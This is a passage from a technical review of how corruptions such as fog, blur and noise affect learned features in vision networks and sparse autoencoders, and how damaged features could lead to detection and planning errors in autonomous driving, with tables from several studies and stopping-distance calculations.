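Pencil sketches are one test of learned features, because they keep an object's outline but remove most of its colour and surface texture. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on three networks' outputs for ordinary ImageNet photographs, then tested them on 50,000 sketches of the same classes. Accuracy fell from 80.1% to 28.8% for a ResNet, a convolutional network trained only on ImageNet. It fell from 79.7% to 53.5% for CLIP and from 83.2% to 62.2% for DINOv2.

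CLIP and DINOv2 learned from larger and more varied collections than the other networks did. Those collections may have included drawings, so the two networks might recognise sketches partly because sketches are familiar. Sketches also consist of sharp dark lines, which blur would remove. The result suggests that newer networks can recognise objects without texture, but not that their shape features would survive blur.

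Simulated noise gives a similar ranking. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) compared a ResNet-50 with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Noise that imitates the random arrival of photons, the main limit on an ideal camera in the dark, lowered the transformer's accuracy from 96.0% to 89.5% and the ResNet's from 89.5% to 10.0%.

With ten equally common classes, a network that gave the same answer for every image would score exactly 10.0%. The ResNet also scored 10.0% when random pixels were set to black or white, which suggests that it could no longer tell the classes apart. Athreya and Rosen had adapted the two networks to the task with different numbers of images, so the gap between their scores may not be due to their designs alone.

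### Classes that break into pieces

Athreya and Rosen also examined how the transformer's activations for each class spread out when the images got worse. Their method, HOLE, works in four steps:

1. **Record.** Run the network on 200 photographs, 20 from each class, and store one layer's activations for each. Each photograph is then a point in a space with many dimensions.
2. **Link.** Join any two points whose distance is below a threshold. The distance is 1 minus their cosine similarity. Points that are connected, directly or through others, form a cluster.
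3. **Raise the threshold.** Every point starts as its own cluster. As the threshold rises, clusters merge until only one is left.
4. **Compare with the classes.** Choose thresholds at which the clusters match the true classes well.

Two measures show how closely the clusters match the classes. *Purity* is the share of photographs whose cluster consists mostly of their own class. *Per-class purity*, despite its name, measures whether a class stays together. It is the share of a class's photographs that fall in the cluster holding the most of them.

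The corrupted images came from CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with the same kinds of corruption as ImageNet-C. The table gives results for the transformer's last layer, averaged over three samples of photographs.

| Corruption | Severity | Accuracy | Clusters | Purity | Per-class purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95.8% | 33 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Fog | 1 | 95.2% | 30 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Fog | 3 | 92.2% | 34 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
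| Fog | 5 | 75.8% | 94 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Motion blur | 1 | 93.8% | 34 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Motion blur | 3 | 85.7% | 76 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Motion blur | 5 | 81.8% | 94 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| JPEG compression | 5 | 80.0% | 89 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Gaussian noise | 5 | 68.3% | 128 | 0.95 | 0.37 |

Under the strongest noise, the number of clusters rose from 33 to 128, and the largest cluster held only 37% of a typical class. Because purity hardly changed, Athreya and Rosen conclude that corruption splits classes into smaller clusters instead of mixing them.

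The clusters in this layer clearly broke up when their number rose from 33 to 94. Ten other samples of clean photographs produced between 18 and 52 clusters, so chance could explain a change from 33 to 34 but not this increase.

The claim that classes don't mix is weaker. When 200 photographs form 128 clusters, most clusters contain only one or two photographs, and a cluster of one is always pure. HOLE's score for choosing thresholds also weights purity more than twice as heavily as keeping classes together. At other thresholds, the same network's classes merged. With Gaussian noise they merged at lower thresholds than on clean images, and with random black and white pixels most classes soon fell into a single cluster.

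A small example shows how classes can both shatter and merge. Suppose the activations of three cats lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and those of three dogs at 6, 7 and 8. Any threshold between 1 and 4 gives one cluster of cats and one of dogs. If corruption moves the cats to 0, 3 and 6 and the dogs to 8, 11 and 14, a threshold below 2 leaves each activation in its own cluster. A threshold of 2.5 joins one cat to one dog, and anything above 3 joins all six. Neighbours of the same class are now further apart than the nearest cat and dog, so whether the classes have shattered or merged depends on the threshold.

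A classifier could still tell the animals apart perfectly by putting its boundary at 7, and position on the line has an AUROC of 1 before and after the corruption. Clusters can therefore shatter without the feature losing its selectivity or the network giving wrong answers. In the real data, shattering and wrong answers usually go together, but not perfectly. The strongest fog and the strongest motion blur both produced 94 clusters and nearly the same per-class purity, yet accuracy was 6 percentage points lower in fog.

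Athreya and Rosen describe fog as the mildest of the four corruptions, which is true at severities 1 and 3, but at severity 5 the network was less accurate in fog than with motion blur or JPEG compression. Even a consistent ranking wouldn't show whether fog or blur is worse for a car, because the severity levels have no common physical scale. The simulated fog also doesn't thicken with distance, and the photographs are only 32 pixels wide.

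The results provide little evidence about features in earlier layers. On clean images, the transformer's classes formed clusters only near the end of the network. The largest cluster held about 23% of a class in the third-last layer, 77% in the next and 87% in the last. An earlier layer might represent legs and wheels well without grouping images by class. In that case, HOLE's measures would not detect the failure of those features.

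### Embeddings that crowd together

In CLIP, corruption seems to do the opposite and bring the activations for different images closer together. *Mint* (Bao, Deng and He, 2025) studied CLIP's *embeddings*, the final lists of activations for each image, which CLIP scales to length 1. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its embedding with embeddings of written descriptions, such as "a photo of a bicycle", and picking the closest.

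Bao and colleagues measured the spread of the embeddings in two parts on CIFAR-100-C, which covers 100 classes and the same 15 corruptions at five severities. The between-class variance is the average squared distance from each class's mean to the mean of all images. The within-class variance is the average squared distance from each image to the mean of its own class.

For every corruption, both variances fell as the severity rose. Bao and colleagues call this *variance collapse* and attribute it to the network representing the corruption as well as the object. Suppose the embeddings of a car and a pedestrian in clear air are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which have a cosine similarity of 0. If fog adds 2 along the third direction, the embeddings become (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2) before scaling, and their similarity rises to 0.8 because they share the fog component.

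Bao and colleagues also analysed a simplified network with two equally common classes. With enough images, the two variances approach

between-class = m / (m + u + s²(k + n))

within-class = (u + s²n) / (m + u + s²(k + n))

Here m is the strength of the class information, u is the variation unrelated to the class, such as different backgrounds, and s is the severity of the corruption. The corruption's effect has a part k that is the same for every image, like a grey veil, and a random part n, like sensor noise.

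The table works out an example with m = 2 and u = 6.

| Condition | Between-class variance | Within-class variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (s = 0) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 to 3 |
| Shared effect only (s = 1, k = 8, n = 0) | 0.125 | 0.375 | 1 to 3 |
| Random effect only (s = 1, k = 0, n = 8) | 0.125 | 0.875 | 1 to 7 |

Both corruptions halve the between-class variance. But the shared corruption also halves the within-class variance, so the classes remain as easy to separate as before, as with the pedestrian feature in fog A. The random corruption makes them harder to separate, as in fog B. Dividing one formula by the other gives m/(u + s²n), which doesn't contain k.

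In this model, a shared effect explains why the embeddings crowd together but not why accuracy falls. Accuracy would fall if the random part grew or if the shared part moved all the embeddings towards the wrong description. Random noise alone would have raised within-class variance, but the variance fell in the experiments, so the shared part was substantial.

Across 76 conditions, including clean images, accuracy correlated with both between-class variance (0.98) and within-class variance (0.86). Because the severity of the degradation affects both variances and accuracy, these correlations alone can't show that low between-class variance causes the errors.

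A better test is to raise the between-class variance and see whether accuracy recovers. Mint, the method for which the study is named, does this while the model is in use:

1. **Guess the classes.** Take a small batch of images and let CLIP classify them. These guesses stand in for the true labels.
2. **Update the averages.** Keep a running mean of the embeddings for each guessed class and for all images so far.
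3. **Find the change.** Calculate how to adjust the network's *normalisation layers*, which rescale activations, so that the variance between the guessed classes rises.
4. **Adjust.** Average this change with those from earlier batches and apply it.

The running means matter because a batch of a few dozen images from 1,000 classes will usually contain at most one image per class. Without them, each class mean would just be the features of that one image, and Mint would push all images apart, including those of the same class.

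Bao and colleagues report that Mint improved accuracy on every corruption benchmark and version of CLIP they tested, and outperformed earlier methods. For at least some of CLIP's errors, the information it needed must have been unfamiliar rather than lost, since the network could use it after a change in scaling.

Mint's theory requires the initial guesses to depend more on the class than on the background or the noise. If thick fog makes most of the guesses wrong, the method could strengthen the wrong distinctions. Mint's adjustments also change the activations that an SAE takes as input, so a label such as "pedestrian legs" would need checking again.

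The crowding in CLIP is consistent with the shattering in HOLE, because corruption can bring all the images closer together while the gaps inside a class grow relative to the gaps between classes. If every distance shrinks by the same factor, the variances that Bao and colleagues measure fall, but HOLE finds the same clusters at a proportionally lower threshold.

### Similar errors with different causes

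Two corruptions can also reduce accuracy by similar amounts while changing the network in different ways. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, the source of the earlier formula R = 1 + b·c, found this in a ResNet-18 that recognises breeds of cats and dogs.

The study used Gaussian blur, which softens an image equally in all directions, rather than motion blur. At the strongest setting, with a standard deviation of 3.2 pixels, a pattern that repeats every 10 pixels keeps about 13% of its contrast, while one that repeats every 34 pixels keeps about 84%. Breeds often differ in fur texture and small facial details, so the fall in accuracy to 25.9% fits the idea that fine details are lost first. But the study didn't test which details the network had lost.

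The experiment measured how small edits to either the animal or the background in each of 444 photographs changed the network's score for the breed it had chosen in the clean photograph. As before, the contributions partly cancel when R is below 1 and reinforce each other when R is above 1.

| Measure | Clean | Strongest noise | Strongest blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.6% | 34.7% | 25.9% |
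| Photographs for which the answer changed | – | 63.7% | 74.8% |
| R for edits to the animal | 1.09 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| R for edits to the background | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Squared net response to background edits | 0.0035 | 0.0015 | 0.0056 |

Noise and blur both increased the cancellation for background edits, but the net response to those edits fell by 57% with noise and rose by 59% with blur. Under blur, the individual contributions grew enough to outweigh the extra cancellation. A researcher who looked only at R would wrongly conclude that blur made the network less sensitive to background edits.

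The preprint's author expected corruption to weaken the cancellation, but it strengthened it instead. The explanation was worked out afterward and is still tentative. The increase also appeared in a separate set of 128 photographs, so it is probably real for this network. About 83% of the change came from the two groups of contributions pointing in more nearly opposite directions, and the rest came from the groups becoming closer in size.

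The network had changed its answer for three quarters of the blurred photographs, but the experiment still measured the score for its original answer. An ablation test on a driving model could have the same problem. If blur makes the model mistake a pedestrian for a post, the researcher should measure how a feature affects both the "pedestrian" score and the "post" score.

### SAE features on other unfamiliar images

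None of these corruption experiments examined individual SAE features. Studies that examined them have mostly changed the subject, background or style of the images, which is very different from bad weather.

Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, trained a sparse autoencoder called PatchSAE on the second-to-last layer of CLIP, using only ImageNet. PatchSAE reads the activations of every image patch, so its 49,152 features can be located in the image.

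One example used two pictures of hens with different styles or backgrounds. A "hen" feature was active on the bird in both pictures, while a "yellow" feature was active only in one and a "net" feature only in the other. The SAE had represented the hen separately from its setting, as a driving model would need to do with a pedestrian in fog.

They also searched four other collections for the images that most activated each feature. When a collection contained the feature's concept, the top images generally showed it. When a collection lacked the concept, the feature was only weakly active or its top images had nothing obvious in common.

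This is encouraging evidence about what features mean, but the images that activate a feature most strongly don't show how often it fails. Suppose a pedestrian feature is active on only 20 of 1,000 foggy pedestrians and on nothing else. Its top ten images will all show pedestrians, so it will look intact even though it misses 98% of the foggy pedestrians. To detect the failure, a researcher would have to check how many of the 1,000 pedestrians activate the feature.

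Lim, Choi and colleagues then asked what changes when developers adapt CLIP to a new task by adding a few trainable inputs. The features' activations changed only slightly, and most of the gain in accuracy came from linking existing features to the new classes differently. If the same were true of fog, retraining could often leave a driving model's features alone and change only how later layers use them. The study used ordinary classification tasks, so this is only a hypothesis for degraded images.

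For each of three networks, Olson and colleagues trained an SAE on the network's outputs for ImageNet photographs. They then trained one linear classifier on the original outputs and another on the SAE features, and tested both on four image collections that share ImageNet's classes but weren't used in training. The table shows the accuracy in percent without and with the SAE.

| Network | New photographs | Pencil sketches | Hard photographs | Artistic renditions |
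|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 75.0 → 75.5 | 62.2 → 63.4 | 58.2 → 61.8 | 75.2 → 66.3 |
| CLIP | 70.2 → 72.5 | 53.5 → 53.8 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 57.5 → 55.8 |
| ResNet | 68.6 → 66.4 | 28.8 → 25.4 | 5.0 → 2.6 | 27.3 → 23.2 |

The hard photographs are natural images that the collection's makers selected because they fool classifiers. The renditions include paintings, cartoons and sculptures.

SAEs were more accurate than the original outputs on unfamiliar images in only five of the twelve comparisons, so Olson and colleagues overstate the result when they write that SAEs do better. On artistic renditions, accuracy fell for all three networks, by almost 9 percentage points for DINOv2. The researchers attribute the ResNet's poor results to its being trained only on ImageNet.

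Where scores improved, they may have done so because the SAE features are more general than the original activations, or because they make the linear classifier easier to train. Olson and colleagues suggest the second explanation as a possibility, and note that tuning the classifiers further might have raised the scores without the SAE. When they trained SAEs with no sparsity penalty, the results were similar to those for the original outputs, which suggests that the gains came from sparsity and not just from the larger number of features. A comparison with partly random SAEs would help to show whether the particular features mattered.

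A classifier can also lose accuracy while its individual features keep their meaning, because it learned from photographs how much weight to give each feature. For example, a "feathers" feature might respond correctly to a painted bird while a "sky" feature stays inactive because the painter left the background blank. The classifier could then choose the wrong kind of bird even though both features had worked.

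Olson and colleagues also report that SAE features can be used to detect images unlike the training data. They measured how accurately different SAEs reconstruct a network's activations for such images, including photographs of textures and of wild plants and animals. Top-K SAEs did well at this, although the type of SAE made little difference to classification.

Accurate reconstruction is useful if the dictionary is meant to describe unfamiliar images, but a disadvantage if a large reconstruction error is supposed to warn that an image is unfamiliar. For example, an SAE that reconstructs foggy activations as well as clear ones would give no warning in fog. These tests didn't include weather, so they don't show whether reconstruction would stay accurate in fog on the road.

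### Why the results seem to disagree

Some of these studies suggest that learned features carry over to new images, while others show a network's representation breaking up.

| Study | Change in the images | Network and layer | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim, Choi and colleagues | New collections, styles and backgrounds | CLIP, second-last layer | What the top images show | Concepts carry over |
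| Olson and colleagues | New photographs, sketches, hard photographs, renditions | DINOv2, CLIP and ResNet, output | Accuracy of a classifier on all features | Five gains, seven losses |
| Athreya and Rosen | Noise, motion blur, fog, compression | ViT-B/16, last layer | Clusters of whole images | Classes shatter when severe |
| Bao and colleagues | 15 corruptions | CLIP, output | Distances between whole images | Embeddings crowd together |

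The choice of network can't explain the whole disagreement, because studies on both sides used CLIP. Its features kept their concepts across collections of photographs, but its embeddings crowded together under corruption. The studies also used different layers, and one layer can make a large difference, as the jump from 23% to 77% in HOLE's results on clean images shows. None of the studies compared several layers on corrupted images, though, so the layer's effect under corruption is unknown.

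The kind of change in the images probably explains more. Strong noise or blur removes part of what an image depicts, whereas sketches and new photographs are usually sharp enough to show it. How far an image departs from the training data also seems to matter. Artistic renditions caused DINOv2's largest loss with an SAE, even though no noise or fog obscures them, while the mildest fog left the transformer's clusters intact.

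The studies also measured different things, so their results could all be true of the same network. A feature can stay selective while clusters break up or embeddings move closer together, and its top images can look right even if it misses almost every person. None of the studies measured the AUROC of a named feature at each severity, the effect of ablating it, or the faithfulness gap of its dictionary.

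An experiment on CLIP could settle much of this disagreement without a driving dataset. A researcher would select a fixed set of PatchSAE's existing features using clear photographs, then measure each feature's AUROC on the same photographs with increasing blur, noise and distance-dependent fog. If AUROC stayed high while the embeddings moved closer together, the studies would disagree mostly because they measured different things. If AUROC fell on those images, a feature's success on new collections of clear photographs would be a poor guide to how well it works in bad weather.

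## When damaged features become driving errors

A damaged "pedestrian legs" feature matters for safety only if it changes the car's path or speed. The car might detect the pedestrian late or not at all, plan as if the road were empty, and then have too little room to correct the plan. The car can compensate for the error at each of these steps, but fog, darkness and blur often weaken those safeguards too.

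### From a weakened feature to a wrong plan

Detectors combine many features, so they can tolerate the loss of one. Suppose the legs add 2 to a pedestrian's score, the torso 3 and the head 1, and the detector reports a person when the score is above 3. If motion blur erases only the legs, the score falls from 6 to 4 and the detector still reports the person. If fog cuts all three contributions to 40% of their normal values, the score falls to 2.4 and the detector misses the person.

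Many driving systems then use a *tracker*, which links detections from successive frames and estimates where each object is heading. Earlier frames can bridge a short gap in the detections. But trackers typically wait for several detections before they accept a new object, because single detections are often false alarms. If a tracker waits for three in a row, and each frame has a probability p of producing one, the average wait in frames is

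(1 − p³) / ((1 − p)·p³)

At ten frames per second, this is 0.33 seconds when p is 0.95 and 1.4 seconds when p is 0.5. A car at 73 km/h travels 22 m in the extra time. The formula treats frames as independent, but steady fog affects all of them, so misses tend to come in long runs.

Unsteady detections also distort an object's estimated speed. If the measured distance to a car ahead jumps by 1 m between two frames 0.1 seconds apart, the raw speed estimate is off by 36 km/h. Averaging over more frames reduces the error but delays the response when the car really brakes.

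The planner, which chooses the path and speed, can sometimes use other information, such as a stored map that may include a stop sign the camera missed. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) points out that maps don't help with temporary signs, such as those at roadworks or on school buses. It also warns that if confidence in an object drops suddenly, the planner might release the brakes too early.

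Radar or lidar can detect objects that the camera misses, but this helps only if the network has learned to use the extra sensor, and it may not have. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) removed the rear camera's images from the input of iPAD, a driving model, and the model's internal features did not change. The model had apparently learned not to use that camera.

### Late detection and stopping distance

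A lower speed can make up for a late detection. A car travelling at v metres per second, with a reaction time of r seconds and braking at a m/s², needs a distance of

d = v·r + v²/(2a)

to stop. At 100 km/h, or 27.8 m/s, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², the car covers 42 m before it brakes and 55 m while braking, about 97 m in total. If fog cuts the detection range to 60 m, the highest speed from which it can still stop is about 73 km/h. At 100 km/h it would hit a stationary obstacle at about 82 km/h, because it would have only 18 m left for braking. On a wet road that allows braking at only 4 m/s², the highest safe speed falls to 60 km/h.

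A car moving at 73 km/h travels 10 m in half a second. If it has just enough room to stop before an obstacle, detecting the obstacle half a second late means hitting it at about 43 km/h.

The formula also connects a feature's sensitivity to a safe speed. In the earlier example of fog with 100 m visibility, contrast falls with distance as exp(−0.03·d). The table shows how far away a detector could find an object if contrast were its only limit, and the highest speed from which the car could stop within that distance on a dry road.

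| Share of clear-air contrast the detector needs | Detection range | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23 m | 37 km/h |
| 30% | 40 m | 56 km/h |
| 16.5% | 60 m | 73 km/h |
| 10% | 77 m | 86 km/h |

Features that are more sensitive to faint contrast can allow a higher speed in the same fog. Real detection ranges also depend on the object's size, the camera's noise and the time the tracker needs.

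### Stop signs in simulated bad weather

Vassilev and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested whether detectors recognise a stop sign early enough for a car to stop. In the driving simulator CARLA, a car approached the sign at 30 mph (48 km/h), and five general-purpose detectors processed each frame. With a reaction time of 1 second on a dry road, the car needs about 26 m to stop. They counted a run as safe if the detectors' average confidence reached 0.75 before the car was that close to the sign and did not drop below 0.75 afterwards.

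The tests covered 972 combinations of cloud, rain, fog, sun position and obstructions, followed by 1,056 harsher ones. Fog and a low sun were the most harmful weather settings. The confidence of one detector, YOLOv8, fell as the fog thickened, even when nothing blocked the sign. The table gives six of the individual runs the paper describes.

| Conditions | Average confidence at 26 m | Distance at which it reached 0.75 for good |
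|---|---|---|
| Clear day, ambulance partly hides sign | About 0 | 13.5 m |
| Night and rain, same ambulance | About 0 | 12.5 m |
| Night, rain and moderate fog, same ambulance | About 0 | 11–12 m |
| Clear day, sign with altered colours and texture | 0.40 | 8 m |
| "Sun glare", altered sign | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Thick fog and low sun, altered sign | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

In all six runs the car would pass the sign before it stopped. In most of them it would reach the sign before it started to brake, because it travels 13.4 m during the reaction time. The main cause in most of these runs was the ambulance, which delayed detection to 13.5 m even on a clear day. Bad weather shortened that distance by only another metre or two.

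The glare run provides no evidence about the effect of glare, because the altered sign gave the same two figures without it. The simulated sun was also 10 degrees below the horizon, which Vassilev and colleagues elsewhere treat as night. The thick-fog run is more informative. Fog and a low sun together cut the confidence at 26 m to 0.02, from 0.40 for the same sign on a clear day.

Averaging the confidence of five detectors makes the test strict. If three detectors are 95% confident and two find nothing, the average is 0.57 and the run fails, even though a car using any one of those three might have stopped. The detectors were trained on everyday photographs rather than driving scenes. CARLA simplifies weather and does not add motion blur at speed.

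Two runs with a real car tested a sign partly hidden by a person, but neither tested bad weather. At 10 mph, average confidence stayed high until the car was about 10 m from the sign, then fell from 0.85 to 0.15 before recovering. A tracker could compensate for such a drop by keeping a stop sign's last known position, since the sign doesn't move. Doing the same for a pedestrian would be riskier.

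### A planner in low light and motion blur

In an *end-to-end* driving model, one network computes the planned path from camera images, so a damaged feature can change the path without causing an observable missed detection. In 2020, *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* used a generative network to add fog to road images and change the steering angles that driving models predicted.

In *RoCA*, Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025) tested a newer model, SparseDrive-S, on simulated low light and motion blur. They used the validation images of nuScenes, a dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore, and compared the planned path with the human driver's path over the next three seconds. The test was *open-loop*, meaning the plan never moved the car, so the planner could neither correct an early mistake nor make it worse.

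RoCA, the method they introduced, trains the planner in three steps:

1. **Build a codebook.** Collect 112 groups of 64 human-driven paths, and learn a list of activations to match each path.
2. **Predict by similarity.** Compare the planner's activations for a new scene with those in the codebook, and blend the paths that belong to the most similar ones.
3. **Fine-tune the planner.** Train it to match this blended path as well as the human driver's path.

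The finished planner does not use the codebook, so it runs as fast as before. When the planner is adapted to new conditions without recorded human paths, the blended path is its only target. The table gives the average distance from the human path and the share of plans that would lead to a collision.

| Version of SparseDrive-S | Clear images | Low light | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.65 m, 0.14% | 0.577 m, 0.145% | 0.729 m, 0.369% |
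| Trained with RoCA | 0.63 m, 0.13% | 0.564 m, 0.129% | 0.671 m, 0.208% |
| Fine-tuned on degraded images with human paths | – | 0.547 m, 0.228% | 0.573 m, 0.118% |
| Adapted with RoCA, no human paths | – | 0.531 m, 0.098% | 0.589 m, 0.146% |
| Adapted with RoCA and human paths | – | 0.526 m, 0.090% | 0.541 m, 0.104% |

Blur led to about two and a half times as many collisions as low light. Yasarla and colleagues write that performance dropped significantly in both conditions, but in their results it dropped only under blur. In low light, the collision rate hardly changed and the path error was lower than on clear images, which suggests that the clear and degraded results are not strictly comparable.

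The result also depends on how much the images were darkened and blurred, and darkening images in software tends to understate the noise in real night images. SparseDrive-S also receives the car's own motion as an input, which may be enough for it to keep driving sensibly in the dark on a simple road.

The collision counts are small. The validation set has about 6,000 samples, so the 0.145% collision rate in low light is about 9 samples, and the 0.369% rate under blur is about 22. RoCA's training reduced the blur count to about 12, which is probably a real improvement, but its effect in low light was only about one sample. Ordinary fine-tuning in low light brought the planned paths closer to the human ones but raised the collision rate from 0.145% to 0.228%. That increase could be chance, but a plan can also be closer to the human path on average and still hit another car.

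### The same scenes in a different style

When a planner does worse on a rainy dataset, the cause may be the rain or unfamiliar roads. *The Constant Eye* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces *navdream*, a benchmark based on 2,304 real driving scenes, to separate these causes. Flux, an image generator, redrew each scene in ten styles while keeping the layout of the road and traffic nearly unchanged. The styles include heavy rain, heavy snow, dusk, digital noise and motion blur, but not fog or full night.

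Wang and colleagues tested three planners that produce paths in different ways, each in three versions. The base version trained only on ordinary images. The second also trained on five of the ten styles. The third trained only on ordinary images but took its features from DINOv3, whose weights stayed frozen. All the tests used the other five styles and scenes set aside for testing.

The score, called EPDMS, is out of 100 here. It is an average of measures such as progress and comfort, multiplied by penalties for at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and running traffic lights. Each cell gives the score on original images, then on restyled ones.

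| Planner | Base version | Trained on five other styles | Frozen DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.5 → 76.0 | 85.2 → 81.9 | 85.7 → 84.8 |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.3 → 80.4 | 86.6 → 82.0 | 87.3 → 86.7 |
| GTRS-Dense | 87.9 → 82.9 | 87.9 → 85.2 | 87.8 → 87.2 |

The base planners' performance fell by 6% to 10%, so "catastrophic collapse" is too strong a description by Wang and colleagues. But at-fault collisions, the rarest and most serious errors, did increase sharply. Of 100 points for avoiding them, LTF lost 2.2 on the original images and 5.3 on the restyled ones, while GTRS-Dense lost 1.0 and 2.3. GTRS-Dense also made less progress along the road, so slowing down compensated for only part of its error.

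Feature maps from one scene are consistent with the driving scores. DINOv3's features looked much the same in every style, while the features from GTRS-Dense's usual network became fragmented and noisy. This is some of the most direct evidence that stable features accompany stable driving, but Wang and colleagues did not change any features to test whether the instability caused the errors.

DINOv3's advantage depends heavily on keeping its weights frozen during driving training. In a separate test with a smaller DINOv3, LTF scored 86.4 on the original images whether those weights were frozen or updated. On restyled images, it scored 84.5 with frozen weights and 79.9 with updated ones. Training on clear driving images apparently replaced some of DINOv3's general features with ones that suited those images better.

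These results are better evidence about unfamiliar information than about lost information because Flux, like CycleGAN, can draw details that a real camera would not have recorded. The scores are also averages over five styles, so they don't include a separate figure for blur or dusk.

### Changing features inside a planner

Intervening on a feature can show whether it affects driving. Motzkus and Bernhard trained an SAE with 256 features on a version of the GTRS planner and inserted it just before the part of the network that scores candidate paths. GTRS has a separate output for each part of the score, such as collisions or progress, so they could measure how each output changed when they replaced a feature's activation with its average value.

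One feature, number 177, had a harmful influence on several outputs, and two others were closely correlated with it. The researchers then set all three to zero in every scene. The scores below, which run from 0 to 1, come from an independent calculation rather than the planner's own predictions.

| Measure | SAE inserted | SAE inserted, three features set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score (EPDMS) | 0.496 | 0.593 |
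| Staying in the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Keeping a safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The planner scored 0.524 without the SAE, so the fair measure of the gain is 0.069. The rest of the improvement only made up for damage from inserting the SAE.

The experiment shows that the three features influenced the planned paths, but not that they corresponded to a specific mistake. Motzkus and Bernhard chose them for their influence and did not say what feature 177 represents. Progress fell by 0.1, so part of the gain may come from more cautious driving. Setting three random features of similar strength to zero would be a useful control. Motzkus and Bernhard report no test in bad weather, so a feature that is harmful in these scenes might be useful in fog.

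In the analysis, features for a car ahead affected the planner's output for traffic-light compliance, probably because a close car ahead often means a junction is near. If fog weakened those features, the planner might respond differently to traffic lights as well as to the car.

The traffic-light output is also at its maximum when a scene contains no traffic light. If fog hid a red light, the planner could rate driving through the junction as fully compliant. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that future models should score violations instead, which would make the outputs easier to interpret. Even with this change, the planner would need an estimate of whether a light would have been visible, because a red light hidden by fog would produce no sign of a violation.

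In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of changing features in a planner that uses one front camera. They edited images to turn a green light red, add a stop sign or add a pedestrian, and recorded which sparse autoencoder (SAE) features changed. They also increased those features directly and measured how much more the planner braked.

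If a feature rises when a red light appears, raising it directly should usually increase braking. When Gagvani and colleagues tested this, the direction of the feature's response matched the direction of its effect on braking in 61% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation between the response and the effect was only 0.172. A drop in a feature's activation in fog is therefore weak evidence that braking will change. They tested the planner only in open loop, and their main experiments did not include bad weather.

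In a test of 9,000 images run with different combinations of route instruction and past motion, the image alone explained 14.3% of the variation in the features. Its interactions with the other two inputs explained another 18.5%, and the route and past motion explained the rest. These shares depend on the choice of routes and motions, but they suggest that a planner might rely on the route and past motion to keep a steady path when the camera image gets worse. In fog, relying on past motion could be dangerous, because the car might continue at its old speed towards something it cannot see.

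### Removing one object at a time

Editing a scene can show which objects a planner responds to without labeling the planner's features. *What Do They See?* (2026) describes Counter-nuScenes, a collection in which image-editing software removes one object at a time from a driving scene and fills the gap with realistic background. A scene with eight objects gives eight edited images, and the change in the model's output measures its response to the missing object. The background needs to be realistic because the model might respond to an unfamiliar black rectangle instead of the object's absence.

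*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) applies the idea to models that explain their driving in words. It removes the object that the model's explanation names as important, to test whether the planned path depends on it. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) removes objects in CARLA, which can delete an object and leave everything else unchanged. However, the planner in that study receives a list of objects instead of camera images, so it could not be used to study fog.

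Neither removal method tests bad weather by itself, but a researcher could combine object removal with simulated fog. The table gives made-up planned speeds for one street.

| | No pedestrian | Pedestrian | Response to pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 50 km/h | 20 km/h | 30 km/h slower |
| Fog | 40 km/h | 35 km/h | 5 km/h slower |

This planner slows down for fog in general but has lost most of its response to the pedestrian. Comparing only the two images without the pedestrian would make the planner look sensibly cautious. The researcher should remove the pedestrian before adding the fog, so that the edit doesn't leave a clear patch in the fog. Scenes where the car would stop anyway, such as at a red light, are unsuitable because removing the pedestrian would not change the plan.

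### How the remedies compare

Developers can change what the planner learns, what enters the network, which features it uses, or how it adjusts on the road. The table lists the measured effects. Its rows can't be ranked against each other because RoCA's figures are collision rates, where lower is better, while navdream's are changes in a score, where higher is better.

| Remedy | Effect on degraded or restyled images | Effect on clear images |
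|---|---|---|
| Training on other styles (navdream) | +1.6 to +5.9 points | −0.7 to +0.7 points |
| RoCA's training | Collisions in blur fell from 0.369% to 0.208% | Collisions fell from 0.14% to 0.13% |
| Frozen DINOv3 features (navdream) | +4.3 to +8.8 points | −0.1 to +1.2 points |
| RoCA's adaptation without human paths | Collisions in blur fell from 0.369% to 0.146% | Not tested after adaptation |

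Training on more styles helped DiffusionDrive least, and its score on clear images fell slightly. Wang and colleagues argue that this kind of training teaches a planner particular styles instead of features that hold across all of them. The results only partly support this, since the training helped all three planners with styles they had not seen. Training on realistic fog and darkness might help more with those conditions, but navdream does not test that.

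Freezing the features barely lowered scores on clear images in navdream's own scenes. In the test with the smaller DINOv3, freezing lowered the score by 0.4 points on a larger set of ordinary scenes and raised it by 4.6 points on restyled ones. However, a frozen network cannot learn new features for driving, so if DINOv3 responds poorly to distant brake lights in fog, training can only change how the later layers use its output.

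A fixed contrast front-end changes the image before it reaches the first trained layer. One simple version replaces each pixel's brightness x with

y = (x − m) / (s + c)

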